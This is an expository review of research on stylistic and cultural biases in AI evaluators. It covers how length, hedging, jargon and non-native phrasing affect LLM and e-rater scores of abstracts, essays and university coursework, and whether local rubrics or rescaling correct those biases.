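Topic is a plausible explanation for the correlation between difficult abstracts and higher AI scores, at least in medicine. Thelwall found that articles mentioning genes or cells tended to get higher AI scores than those mentioning patients or questionnaires. Laboratory biology uses many long words, so a model that favored genetics would give difficult abstracts higher scores even if style had no effect on its scores. It is harder to see which topics would have the same effect in philosophy. Scoring matched rewrites of the REF abstracts would show how much of the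 correlation is due to style.

### Length

ChatGPT tended to give longer abstracts higher scores in the humanities, with correlations of 0.218 in history, 0.214 in philosophy and 0.194 in English, but lower scores in clinical medicine (−0.311) and biological sciences (−0.188). Across all subjects, *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?* found significant positive correlations in 22 and negative ones in seven. Of the 15 significant correlations between length and expert scores, 12 were negative.

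These results count against the idea that ChatGPT applies one norm about length everywhere, because an evaluator that simply gave higher scores to long abstracts would do so in medicine too. ChatGPT may have learned something about how each field writes. Medical journals often require structured abstracts, with headings such as "Methods" and "Results", and set strict word limits. However, the topic explanation could also account for the results if the shorter abstracts in clinical medicine came mostly from laboratory biology and the longer ones from studies of patients.

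The negative relationship between abstract length and score in medicine also depends on the sample. *Research evaluation with ChatGPT* used 117,650 articles from journals in 26 fields and controlled for publication year and the first author's country. Longer abstracts got higher scores in all 26 fields, and the relationship was statistically significant in 23. Medicine had one of the five strongest relationships. A disproportionate number of the low-scoring medical journals in that sample came from countries where English isn't the main language. Some of them published mainly in other languages, and translation may have shortened their abstracts. The REF articles, by contrast, were chosen by British departments as their best. Neither sample shows whether lengthening a medical abstract without adding information would change its score.

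In the humanities, ChatGPT may be rewarding abstracts for the information they contain. A long philosophy abstract can include some of the argument, which the experts could read in the article itself. *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?* (2026) points out that the abstract can have a particularly strong influence on the score even when a model reads the full text, so an author may still gain from writing an informative one.

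Experiments on chatbot answers can separate length from information. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite answers to make them wordier, then rewrite the wordy versions to undo the change. They compared these two rewrites so that neither text had the advantage of being the original. The models tested chose the wordier answer about 60 percent of the time. For the general models acting as judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet), length was one of the two features on which their preferences differed most from those of humans.

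Some newer reward models are instead biased against long answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave five reward models school mathematics problems with a wrong answer, a correct answer of about 171 words, and a wordier correct answer of about 477. A model unaffected by length would prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often whether the correct answer was short or long. An older model, based on DeBERTa, did better when the correct answer was long. Several of the newer ones did worse, sometimes choosing a short wrong answer over a long correct one. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues think this overcorrected.

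A correction that a developer designed for chatbots could become a writing norm for everyone whose work the model scores. A penalty for length, for example, might suit a field that values brevity but disadvantage authors in a field where they have to explain an opponent's view before replying to it.

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found that models that reasoned before giving a verdict were less susceptible to every bias it tested, including the preference for longer answers. Studies of older judges may therefore overstate how much newer ones favor length.

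### Hedging

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced EMBER, the first large test of how AI judges respond to doubt. The test started with 2,000 chatbot answers to factual questions. People had already marked each answer right or wrong. GPT-4o then added some of the phrases language models use most to express doubt or confidence, such as "I'm not sure" or "very confidently", and human annotators checked that the results sounded natural. An AI judge saw the question, a reference answer and the chatbot's answer, and decided whether the chatbot was correct.

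The table shows how often each judge accepted correct answers from GPT-4.

| Judge | No marker | With doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 47.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% |

The small Llama model rejected more than half of the correct answers that expressed doubt, while the larger Llama model's judgments hardly changed. The researchers conclude that bigger models are more robust, but GPT-4o lost far more accuracy than GPT-3.5 Turbo, so size can't be the whole explanation. Human judges who marked a sample of the answers were right 87.3 percent of the time when the answers had no markers of certainty or doubt, and 87.0 percent when they expressed doubt.

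In EMBER, expressions of doubt barely affected Llama 3 70B's judgments when it had a reference answer, but affected them strongly when it had to choose between two texts. It chose GPT-4o's answers over GPT-3.5 Turbo's 58.6 percent of the time. After the researchers added expressions of doubt to GPT-4o's answers, that fell to 22.8 percent.

Those judges are now old, but several later studies have found a similar penalty. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?*, Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2025) gave seven language models pairs of answers to job-interview questions, one confident and one hedged, with the same content. Every model scored the hedged answers lower. Hedged answers averaged 2.610 on a five-point scale, about 20 percent below the confident answers' average of 3.276. The paper's figure of 25.6 percent is roughly how much higher the confident answers scored. The study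 had no scores from human interviewers, so it doesn't show whether the models were harsher than people would have been.

In 2026, Fein and colleagues found that all five of their reward models penalized expressions of doubt. On average, the models picked the correct answer 22.6 percent less often when it expressed doubt. They also preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same answer stated with doubt, although an ideal evaluator would prefer the doubtful version.

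The same study gives a reason to think that the penalty is fairly general. A reward model represents each text as a long list of numbers, *h*, just before it produces a score. Fein and colleagues averaged this list over hedged answers and over direct ones, and scaled the difference between the two averages to length 1 to get a direction, *p*. They then removed whatever part of *h* lay along that direction:

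> new *h* = *h* − (*p* · *h*) *p*

This reduced the penalty in every model without changing average accuracy on a broad test of reward models. It worked for both arithmetic and general knowledge, and on varied prompts that weren't used to find the direction. If so much of the penalty lies along one direction, a model probably applies a similar penalty to many kinds of text.

The study by Li and colleagues comes closest to examining academic prose. When their rewriters made a paper's claims and novelty sound more cautious, its rating fell by 0.35 on average. Assertive versions were 12 percentage points more likely than cautious ones to get a 6 or above, the level of an acceptable paper. The changes affected scores for soundness and contribution more than those for presentation, so the reviewers seem to have taken a confident tone as evidence of better research.

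The effect of cautious claims depended heavily on the reviewer. Under the ordinary review instructions, GPT-5 mini scored papers about 0.38 points lower when their claims were cautious, whichever model did the rewriting. GPT-5.5 scored them the same or 0.16 points lower, depending on the rewriting model. Judges in 2026 can still penalize caution, but at least one strong model hardly does.

Kousha and Thelwall suggest telling the model to ignore language style. Li and colleagues tried strict instructions that told reviewers not to reward presentation unless it changed the scientific assessment. The instructions made reviewers harsher, lowering ratings by 1.36 points on average. They did not appear to reduce the effect of cautious wording, since the difference between assertive and cautious versions grew from 0.47 to 0.61.

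A penalty for hedging would affect some disciplines more than others. At the rates Hyland counted, an 8,000-word philosophy paper contains about 148 hedges, and a mechanical engineering paper of the same length about 66. If an evaluator deducted the same amount for each hedge, the philosophy paper would lose more than twice as much.

An evaluator that marks down hedges in philosophy would be imposing an engineering norm only if engineers also mark them down in their own field. If engineers don't care either way, as the human judges in EMBER didn't, the evaluator weights style wrongly in both fields, though it does more damage in one.

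None of these studies tested how the penalty for hedging affects fields that hedge at different rates. Chatbot answers are also weak evidence about academic prose, because "I'm not sure" describes the writer's knowledge, whereas a philosopher's "it seems" may limit a claim or leave room for an objection. In EMBER, the doubt had no bearing on whether the answer was correct, but replacing "causes" with "may cause" in a research paper changes the claim, and a human reviewer might reasonably find the weaker claim less important. Li and colleagues didn't collect human ratings of their rewrites, so we don't know whether machine-learning researchers would also have taken off 0.35 points. Comparing ratings of hedged and unhedged versions of the same text in two fields would settle much of this.

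### Jargon, lists and vagueness

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested jargon the same way they tested length. One of their examples turns a plain sentence about exercise and blood pressure into one where physical activity "facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis". They collected three human opinions on each of 100 pairs of answers and took the majority view. Four reward models disagreed with that view more than half the time on average, and they chose the answer with jargon much more often than people did.

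The models probably exaggerated a slight preference in their training data. In a sample of those data, when only one of two answers contained jargon, annotators chose the one with jargon 54.4 percent of the time. This may have had little to do with the jargon itself, since technical words often come with better information. In the matched pairs, where the information was supposed to be the same, people liked jargon less.

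But these people were crowd workers in the United States and Britain, reading answers to everyday questions. They are the right baseline for a chatbot that advises the public about exercise. A cardiologist reading a cardiology paper may want *hemodynamic* because it is more exact than the plain alternative, and might agree with the reward models. The study therefore shows that the weight the models give jargon is wrong for general readers, but it doesn't show whether that weight is right for specialists. AI reviewers scored the more formal, technical versions of the machine-learning rewrites 0.11 points higher than the plainer ones, but there were no human ratings for comparison, so this doesn't settle the question either.

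The models' strong preference for lists, by contrast, was not an error. They chose an answer in list form 89.5 percent of the time, but people liked the lists about as much, and reward models disagreed with people on only about 15 percent of pairs. A similar preference would be an error in a field where writers argue in continuous prose. A numbered list of a philosopher's premises might help readers, but a whole paper in bullet points would lose the reasoning that connects them. The answers tested were short responses to single questions, so the 89.5 percent figure is a poor guide to how the models would judge an essay.

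Machine-learning papers often list their contributions near the start. Li and colleagues tested a similar habit and found that papers that announced their contributions scored 0.14 points higher than papers that worked them into the narrative. Machine-learning reviewers may want these announcements. An evaluator that rewarded them in history papers would be imposing machine learning's norm on another field, but the experiment included no history papers.

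Bharadwaj and colleagues tested for vagueness using questions about research on language technology, comparing answers that made a few specific claims with answers that made many broad ones. Both kinds of evaluator chose the vague answers much more often than people did. It is hard to think of a field that would want this, so the preference is better described as bad judgment than as another community's norm.

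Further training can change these weights. Bharadwaj and colleagues took answers that annotators had rejected, added one of the features to each, and trained the reward models to prefer the answers annotators had chosen over these altered versions. Disagreement with people fell by 17.1 percentage points for jargon and 22.8 for vagueness. For lists it rose from 12.6 to 17.3 percent, because the models had already been close to human preferences and the training overcorrected. The same could happen with jargon in a specialist field, where a reward model trained to suit the crowd workers might start to mark down a cardiologist for using the correct term.

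## Do AI graders mark down students who write in other languages' or cultures' conventions?

Essays by people writing in a second language can differ from native speakers' essays in three main ways. They may contain errors, such as "he go". They may contain phrasing that readers understand but a native speaker wouldn't choose, which could be called a written accent. Or they may organize an argument differently, for example by saving the main point for late in the essay, a pattern described in contrastive rhetoric.

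Whether a grader should take off points depends on whether the writing shows errors, an accent, or an unfamiliar organization. Penalizing errors is fair on an English exam, which is partly a test of them. An accent makes writing only slightly harder to read, and marking it down is hard to justify when the subject is history or physics. Marking down an unfamiliar organization is the clearest case of norm imposition, because the student may have organized the essay exactly as a good school taught. Most research on automated grading doesn't separate errors from accent, and hardly any of it examines organization.

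### Essay scoring before chatbots

By the late 1990s the testing company ETS, which runs the TOEFL exam in English as a foreign language, was scoring essays with a program called e-rater. It measures features of an essay and adds them up, using weights that best reproduce human readers' scores, and isn't a language model. Among the features the early version used most often was the number of terms that develop an argument, such as "for example" and "because". A student who left the connections between ideas unstated would probably have lost points.

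Burstein and Chodorow (1999), in *Automated Essay Scoring for Nonnative English Speakers*, compared the scores, out of six, that e-rater and human readers gave to 1,138 essays on two questions. E-rater scored Spanish speakers 0.26 points lower than the humans did on one question and 0.38 lower on the other. It scored Arabic speakers about 0.15 lower on both, and Chinese speakers 0.03 and 0.12 higher. Burstein and Chodorow didn't establish which features caused the gaps.

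A larger gap appeared on the GRE, a graduate admissions exam, in a study that Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali first published in 2012 and summarized in *Comparison of Human and Machine Scoring of Essays* (2014). When test takers in mainland China wrote about a general issue, e-rater gave them an average of 3.74 and human readers gave 3.29. The difference was small in Taiwan, where people also speak Chinese. Bridgeman and colleagues suspected that the gap came from coaching schools in mainland China, which encouraged students to memorize long stretches of generic, grammatical text. Human readers were trained to give low scores to off-topic text, but e-rater couldn't detect it. On the GRE's other task, which asks for an analysis of an argument, e-rater gave African Americans slightly lower scores than humans did, 3.1 compared with 3.3.

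Ramineni, Williamson and Weng (2014), in *Understanding Average Score Differences Between e-rater and Humans*, investigated why the scores differ. On average, e-rater scored 4,005 essays from China 0.45 points higher than humans did, but its averages for Japan, Korea and Taiwan were within 0.03 points of the human averages. The essays from China had more language errors than average, but they were also longer, used more sophisticated vocabulary and scored higher for organization, which e-rater measured by counting the parts of the essay. After experts rescored 403 essays on which e-rater and humans disagreed most, the researchers concluded that e-rater was too lenient about errors, overvalued length and occasionally undervalued content.

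How the scores were put together also mattered. Ramineni and Williamson (2018), in *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e-rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans*, found that human readers seemed to apply rules, whereas e-rater added up weighted features. For instance, a reader might give any essay full of errors no more than a three, while in e-rater's sum, length and vocabulary can make up for the errors.

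The largest gap favored foreign students who had memorized a conventional English form that e-rater rewarded, contrary to the usual worry that AI graders mark such students down. A group gap can therefore come from coaching, and needn't reflect anything about a language or the way its speakers think. This gap had little effect on students because ETS used e-rater on the GRE only to check human scores. When the human and e-rater scores disagreed, another person read the essay.

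### An experiment with 180 altered answers

Comparing groups of students can't separate the way they write from how well they write. Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by comparing versions of the same answer. They wrote correct answers to 20 questions in each of mathematics, programming and essay writing, then made three altered versions of each answer. One had errors in grammar, spelling and punctuation, one was informal, and one used phrasing typical of non-native speakers. Two open models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, scored all the answers from 1 to 10.

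This table shows how many points the altered essays lost, on average, compared with the originals.

| Alteration | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammar errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |

All six essay penalties were statistically significant. Outside essays, the only significant penalty was the 0.40 points Qwen deducted for non-native phrasing in mathematics. Llama deducted 0.35 points for informal mathematics, but with only 20 answers this could have been chance. Across all the mathematics and programming conditions, scores changed by an average of only about 0.07 points for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen.

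The absence of a penalty in mathematics is only limited reassurance, because all the original answers were correct and both models gave nearly perfect scores to most of the mathematics whatever its style. The experiment had no half-right answers, which would be a harder test because the marker has to judge from the wording whether the student understood the method.

The prompt told the models not to penalize grammar, spelling, punctuation, writing style, informal language or non-standard English, but they did so anyway. Jadhav and colleagues conclude that prompts can't fully override associations the models learned in training. But every answer was scored with this instruction, so we can't tell whether it reduced the penalties. Strict instructions also failed to remove the effect of wording when Li and colleagues had AI reviewers assess machine-learning papers.

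The content of the essays may also have changed when they were made informal. This is easy to rule out in mathematics, where "Boom x = 4" is as correct as a formal sentence that reaches the same result. But suppose an essay argues that social media may worsen anxiety in some teenagers, and the informal version says "social media totally messes kids up". That is a broader claim with less support, and a careful marker could fairly give it a lower score. Jadhav and colleagues report no outside check for changes like this. If the informal essays lost some precision, part of the 1.90 points was a penalty for content.

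This objection is weaker for non-native phrasing, because an odd preposition or a missing article seldom changes an essay's claims. Some of the penalty for such phrasing is therefore very likely a response to style.

The researchers gave each question a human score for its content, but only the models graded the informal and non-native versions of the essays, so the models' penalties can't be compared with teachers'. Many teachers would take points off an argumentative essay written in slang, although these models had been told not to.

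The "non-native" versions also combine errors with accent. Jadhav and colleagues list misused articles and unusual prepositions alongside phrases translated directly from another language. Their example is "We subtract 5 from both the sides: 2x is becoming 8", which an American teacher might correct but resembles everyday Indian English. Both models penalized these versions more than twice as much as versions with plain grammar errors. This suggests that an accent can lower a grade more than mistakes do, but the researchers didn't match the number of changes, so the penalty may be larger because the non-native versions were altered more. All the altered essays kept their original order of argument, so the experiment didn't test how the models grade organization.

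### First languages in the TOEFL

In *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, Gayed (2026) tested an AI grader on 12,100 TOEFL essays from 2006 and 2007, with 1,100 by native speakers of each of 11 languages. The grader was Google's Gemma 3 27B, which Gayed had trained further on 480 other essays with human scores. At least two ETS raters had scored each TOEFL essay on a five-point scale, but the public data include only a low, medium or high band.

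The model put 78 percent of the essays in the same band as the ETS raters and was off by more than one band only twice. Within each band, however, it scored speakers of German, French, Italian and Spanish higher than speakers of Japanese, Korean and Chinese, by 0.21 points among low essays, 0.33 among medium ones and 0.30 among high ones. These differences moved some essays into a different band. When the raters had scored an essay high, the model agreed 85.6 percent of the time if the writer spoke German and 51.6 percent if the writer spoke Japanese.

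The last column of the table shows how many standard deviations the model's scores for each group were above or below the average for essays in the same band.

| First language | Essays that ETS rated high | Model's offset |
|---|---|---|
| German | 61.2% | +0.55 |
| Hindi | 58.4% | +0.29 |
| French | 41.8% | +0.32 |
| Spanish | 41.6% | +0.11 |
| Turkish | 35.8% | −0.01 |
| Telugu | 31.5% | −0.10 |
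| Italian | 28.5% | −0.01 |
| Chinese | 25.0% | −0.23 |
| Korean | 23.0% | −0.34 |
| Arabic | 18.1% | −0.24 |
| Japanese | 17.1% | −0.34 |

Gayed rules out the explanation that the model favored the languages most common in its extra training. Korean and Spanish speakers wrote nearly the same number of those training essays, 56 and 52, but their offsets have opposite signs. Two explanations remain. Each band covers a range of scores, so German speakers' medium essays may really be better, on average, than Korean speakers' medium essays. Or the model may be reacting to features that ETS's rubric isn't meant to measure, and Gayed suggests characteristic errors, sentence structure and rhetorical organization. Without the raters' exact scores, Gayed can't tell which explanation is right.

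The table suggests that the model's offsets reflect proficiency. The languages come in almost the same order in both columns, with a rank correlation of about 0.96. If the model were marking down particular rhetorical traditions, its offsets would have no obvious reason to follow the raters' view of how well each group wrote. French and Italian are closely related, yet their speakers are a third of a standard deviation apart. However, the raters could have been marking down the same traditions, and this comparison wouldn't reveal a norm they shared with the model.

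Real differences within the bands probably don't explain the whole gap. If each group's true scores follow a bell curve that fits the percentages in ETS's three bands, the European group would average about 0.1 points more than the East Asian group in the medium band. Rater error might raise this to about 0.2, because a stronger group's medium essays include more that the raters underrated. The model's gap was 0.33, so on this rough calculation the model gave some extra weight to features that go with proficiency, such as correct grammar and fluent phrasing. That would penalize errors or accent, and the data don't show which.

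### Essays by American students

Two studies tested GPT-4o on a public collection of argumentative essays from American schools. In one, Matt Johnson and Mo Zhang of ETS found that the model marked down Asian American students more than others. GPT-4o scored 13,121 essays on a scale of 1 to 6 and gave an average of 2.8, compared with 3.7 from human raters, according to The Hechinger Report. Its scores were about 0.9 points lower than the human raters' for white, Black and Hispanic students, but 1.1 points lower for Asian Americans, who averaged 3.2 from GPT-4o and 4.3 from the human raters. Johnson and Zhang don't know why the gap was larger for Asian Americans.

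GPT-4o most likely scored Asian American students lower than human raters did because it gives few high marks, not because of writing conventions. It put the average essay 1.8 points above the bottom of the scale, while humans put it 2.7 points above, so the model shrank the distance by a third. Shrinking the Asian American average in the same way gives 3.2, which is the average GPT-4o gave. Human raters gave 732 essays a perfect six, while GPT-4o gave a six to only three. Asian Americans had the highest scores in the collection, so a shortage of high marks lowers their scores most. These averages are rounded, and a proper test would compare students of different ethnicities whose essays had the same human score. Ethnicity is also a poor guide to language, since many Asian Americans grew up speaking English.

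In *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o score 5,592 essays on six topics, 561 of them by non-native speakers. In a separate session, the model predicted whether each essay's author was a native speaker. When the prediction was right, the errors in non-native writers' scores were on average 0.21 points larger than those in native writers' scores. When the prediction was wrong or uncertain, the errors were slightly smaller for non-native writers than for native writers.

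The experiment doesn't show that GPT-4o gives essays lower scores because it identifies the writers as non-native speakers. GPT-4o wasn't asked about the writer's language when it scored the essays. Essays that are easy to identify as non-native probably have more errors and more traces of the writer's first language, and either could affect the score directly. To test whether identification itself affects the score, researchers would have to give the model different information about who wrote the same essay.

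GPT-4o also wasn't very good at guessing whether students were native speakers, averaging about 82 percent accuracy. In five of the six topics, more than 92 percent of the students were native speakers, so answering "native" every time would have been right more often. Two-thirds of the non-native writers wrote on the sixth topic, distance learning, so it dominates the overall result. In separate regressions for each topic, correct guesses were associated with significantly larger scoring errors for non-native writers in three topics and significantly smaller errors in one. Yang and colleagues don't state whether the scores were too high or too low. The result is a reason to check GPT-4o's scores for non-native students, but it doesn't establish that the model marks them down.

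### Judging in Chinese

AI evaluators also grade work in languages other than English, where an evaluator's poor command of the language could be mistaken for prejudice against it. Yin (2026) tested this in *Does the Judge Prefer English?* with 419 pairs of answers from LLMBar, where one answer in each pair objectively follows its instructions better. A language model translated every instruction and both answers into Chinese and into a mixture of Chinese and English, and was told to preserve any mistakes. Four judges then chose the better answer in each version.

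A tie counts as half right in the table's accuracy figures. The last column shows how often a judge's verdict on the Chinese version differed from its verdict on the English one.

| Judge | English | Chinese | Mixed | Verdict changed in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.5% | 87.8% | 88.9% | 11.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.8% | 83.7% | 82.9% | 11.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.9% | 74.3% | 74.4% | 14.2% |
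| GPT-4.1 Mini | 78.8% | 72.8% | 73.0% | 14.4% |

Every judge was most accurate in English. Faulty translations could explain some of the changed verdicts, but leaving out 19 pairs that an automatic check had flagged made little difference. Many of the changes probably come from the judges' general instability. When Yin swapped the order of the two answers in English, Claude Haiku changed its verdict 13.6 percent of the time and DeepSeek 9.3 percent, nearly as often as when the language changed. Instability alone wouldn't lower the accuracy of all four judges in Chinese, though, so they seem to judge somewhat worse in that language.

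A judge can perform worse in Chinese without preferring English. Yin also showed the judges the better answer in English beside its Chinese translation. The four judges called it a tie between 82 and 98 percent of the time, and when they did choose, all four chose the Chinese version more often. Zhou and colleagues had found that most judges favored English, at least when the question was in English, but their test compared right answers with wrong ones. Yin's judges could call a tie between two equally good answers, so a slight preference for English might not have changed their verdicts.

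An English answer translated into Chinese keeps its English organization, so neither experiment tests how a judge would treat an essay that a Chinese writer planned in Chinese. The results for Chinese advertisements in WritingPreferenceBench come closer because the pairs weren't translations, but language models wrote the advertisements.

*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) concludes that researchers tend to trust AI judges too much in multilingual work and for languages with little digital text. The review began with 650 language-technology papers that mentioned such judges and found only 33 that used them in these settings. Most of these studies relied on a single judge model, and only one combined the verdicts of several. The paper is mainly about whether the judges are accurate, not whether they impose writing norms.

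### School essays in Estonian and Korean

Results from Estonia are encouraging. Estonian has only about 900,000 native speakers, so AI models have had much less Estonian than English to learn from. Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues (2026), in *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*, tested OpenAI and Google models on 1,545 argumentative essays from 2024 trials of the exams students take at the end of basic and upper secondary school. The models received the Estonian rubric but no graded examples. They performed comparably to human raters, and their scores tended to fall within the range of the human scores.

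This is the right comparison for detecting norm imposition, because the human raters were Estonians marking by Estonian standards. If a model had a very different standard for a good essay, its scores should have differed from the raters' scores more than those differed from each other. However, human scores vary widely, so a model with a moderate bias could still fall within their range. In the actual upper secondary exam in 2024, 8.5 percent of essays needed a third marker because the first two differed by more than 30 percent, and 60 percent of the 96 appeals led to a higher score.

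Estonian conventions may also be fairly close to English ones. The rubric for the younger students gives points for an introduction, use of source material, argumentation and a conclusion, which would suit an American classroom. Good results in Estonia show that an AI grader can work well in a small language, but they are weaker evidence about how it would handle an unfamiliar form of essay.

A rubric's wording can decide which kind of writing scores higher, even when the graders are human. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, Park and Han (2026) examined the scores that three students of Korean language and literature gave to 30 argumentative essays in Korean, six written by school students and 24 by four language models. On a 100-point rubric, the AI essays averaged 71.8 and the school students' essays 53.4.

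Spelling and appropriate register, two of the rubric's 16 criteria, accounted for 45 percent of that gap. All three readers gave every AI essay full marks for spelling. But the students had the highest average for natural Korean phrasing, 3.9 points compared with 2.2 to 3.1 for the models, and they also led on creative content. Under this rubric, the AI essays gained far more points for avoiding errors than they lost for less natural phrasing.

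The evidence for this accent in AI-written Korean is weak. The readers often disagreed about which phrasing was natural, the study included only six student essays, and the readers had helped write the rubric after learning which earlier essays were by AI. The study used no AI graders, but it gives a reason to test whether they might miss the kind of unnatural Korean that language models write, or even prefer it to a student's more natural phrasing.

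### Organization

We don't yet know whether AI graders mark students down for a culturally different way of arguing, because none of these studies gave an AI grader the same essay organized in two ways. Gayed mentions organization only as one possible cause of the gaps in the TOEFL scores, and most of the evidence on how e-rater treats organization comes from essays that followed the English pattern. The small experiment described earlier, in which English readers gave lower ratings to texts with a Japanese organization, did not test AI graders.

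The test should be easier to run than the one with informal essays, because rearranging an argument changes fewer words and so leaves less doubt about whether the content has changed. A researcher could take an essay that opens with its thesis, move the thesis to the end, and adjust only the transitions. Adding grammar errors to half of the essays in each order would then show whether a late thesis lowers the grade more or less than bad grammar does.

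If the essay was written for a Japanese school, Japanese teachers should also score both versions. They might prefer the early thesis too, since English organization also helped the Japanese readers in the small experiment. If they do, an AI with the same preference wouldn't be imposing an outside norm.

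## Does giving the evaluator local standards fix the problem?

Pasting local standards into an AI evaluator's prompt, such as a university's marking criteria or a journal's advice to reviewers, has helped much more in some cases than in others. Corsi and colleagues tried this on 761 pieces of undergraduate work from three English universities, and it hardly helped. In law exams it has helped a great deal, at least with some models. The rubrics in the two cases were very different in kind, which probably explains much of the contrast.

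### Three psychology departments

The work came from psychology degrees at Cambridge, Manchester Metropolitan and Nottingham, where staff had already marked it for credit. In March 2026, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash marked it again. Every prompt described the model as an experienced examiner at the relevant university.

Corsi and colleagues first tried 27 prompts, which varied in three ways, on a fifth of the work. Each prompt contained no rubric, a one-line description of each grade band, or the university's full criteria. It either left out the local spread of marks, gave the percentage of past work in each band, or gave the percentages with a warning that language models tend to bunch marks in the middle. The researchers also had the model give a mark directly, consider each criterion first, or choose a degree class and then a mark within it. For each model, they picked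 the prompt with the smallest errors and used it on the other 608 pieces.

This table gives the best quadratic weighted kappa that any model or combination of models reached at each university, and the average error of the three models' combined marks on the 100-point scale.

| University | Pieces of work | Best kappa | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 106 | 0.616 | 5.2 |
| Nottingham | 138 | 0.420 | 5.2 |
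| Manchester Metropolitan | 364 | 0.345 | 8.3 |

Of the three models, GPT-5.4 had the highest kappa at Cambridge but the lowest at Nottingham and Manchester, so the Cambridge results would have been a poor basis for choosing a model for the other two universities.

The full criteria made no difference to Claude or GPT-5.4 and increased Gemini's average error by 1.3 points. Two of the three selected prompts contained no rubric, and the third had only the one-line descriptions. The percentages in each band reduced the error by about half a point for Claude and Gemini but not for GPT-5.4. The warning about bunching helped none of the models and made Claude slightly worse. Telling models to ignore style had similarly failed to stop them from penalizing it.

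All three selected prompts included the percentages, and two also named the criteria, so the models always had some local information. It is also hard to say which prompt suits which university. For example, Gemini's best prompt at Cambridge included the full rubric, but that result is based on only 27 pieces of work.

The study covers one discipline in one country, and the three universities' published criteria had a lot in common. It tests whether an evaluator that works at one institution will work at another, but it has no data on whether an evaluator that suits psychology would suit philosophy.

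Still, the mix of marks accounts for only 0.4 points of the 3.1-point gap in average error between the universities. The models generally made larger errors on work marked outside the 60s, and Manchester Metropolitan had a larger share of such work than Cambridge. Even on work that staff had marked in the 60s, the average error was 5.4 points at Manchester Metropolitan and 2.4 at Cambridge. The assignments, the students' writing or less consistent human marking could explain the difference. Each piece had a single agreed mark, so the researchers couldn't check how far two local markers would have differed.

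At Manchester Metropolitan, the combined AI marks were on average 6.0 points too low for research reports but only 1.4 points too low for essays, and all three models marked the reports harshly. The models may have marked reports down for not developing an argument the way an essay does, which would mean imposing one genre's norms on another. But the researchers noticed this difference while exploring the data, and staff may have marked the reports generously.

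### Bunched marks and how to stretch them

When two pieces of work differed by 10 points in the human marks, the AI marks differed by only 2.5 to 3 points on average. The combined marks were 11.6 points too high for work that staff had marked below 50, and 11.9 points too low for work they had given a First (the top degree class, 70 or above). As in Sunkavalli's audit, some of this is a statistical artefact.

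Some of the remaining bunching may come from poor ranking. A marker who can only partly tell strong essays from weak ones makes smaller errors by staying near the middle. If the marker's correlation with the true marks is 0.5, the marks that minimize squared error have half their spread. The models' marks had between 0.46 and 0.83 of the human spread, and their correlations with the human marks were mostly between 0.35 and 0.65, so they weren't bunched much more than this would predict. Choosing each prompt by its squared error would also have favored marks near the middle.

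A university could try to undo the bunching by rescaling the marks. Suppose experts give three essays 50, 60 and 70. Two AI evaluators both give the essays 45, 50 and 55, but in different orders. Doubling each AI mark and subtracting 40 gives both evaluators the same average and spread as the experts.

| Essay | Experts | First AI | First AI, rescaled | Second AI | Second AI, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
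| A | 50 | 45 | 50 | 50 | 60 |
| B | 60 | 50 | 60 | 55 | 70 |
| C | 70 | 55 | 70 | 45 | 50 |

The first AI had the essays in the right order, so rescaling removes all of its error. The second AI put essay C, the best one, last, perhaps because it follows conventions that the AI marks down. Rescaling leaves essay C last and raises the second AI's average error from 10 points to 13. Any formula that uses only the marks, and gives higher marks to essays that already had higher marks, keeps the order the same, so rescaling can correct errors in severity but not in ranking.

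Corsi and colleagues found much the same with real marks. Adding 3.9 points to all of Claude's marks reduced its average error from 7.4 points to 6.7. Stretching the marks as well raised kappa slightly further, from 0.459 to 0.491, so a university that looked only at kappa would have thought this an improvement. But it also increased the average error to 7.6 points, which was worse than no correction.

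Asking the evaluator to use a different scale from the start has less predictable effects. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had six models score the same items from 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. After conversion to a common scale, the three sets of scores mostly matched for fairly objective tasks but often differed for open-ended writing, so the choice of scale had changed the judgments as well as the numbers. Overall, the models agreed best with 12 graduate students on the 0-to-5 scale, but the best scale depended on the task.

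### What the AI marks followed

Surface features of the writing predicted the AI marks much better than the human marks. Corsi and colleagues measured 33 features of each piece, including vocabulary, sentence length and spelling errors. The combined AI marks correlated reliably with 20 of them and the human marks with five. Summary measures of the features, together with the university, explained 32 to 37 percent of the variation in each model's marks, compared with 11 percent for the human marks.

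Noise in human marking makes human marks harder to predict, but it is unlikely to explain the whole gap. If two markers' scores correlated at only 0.47, the bottom of the range for psychology degrees, the features would explain about 24 percent of the variation in perfectly reliable human marks, which is still below the figure for any of the models.

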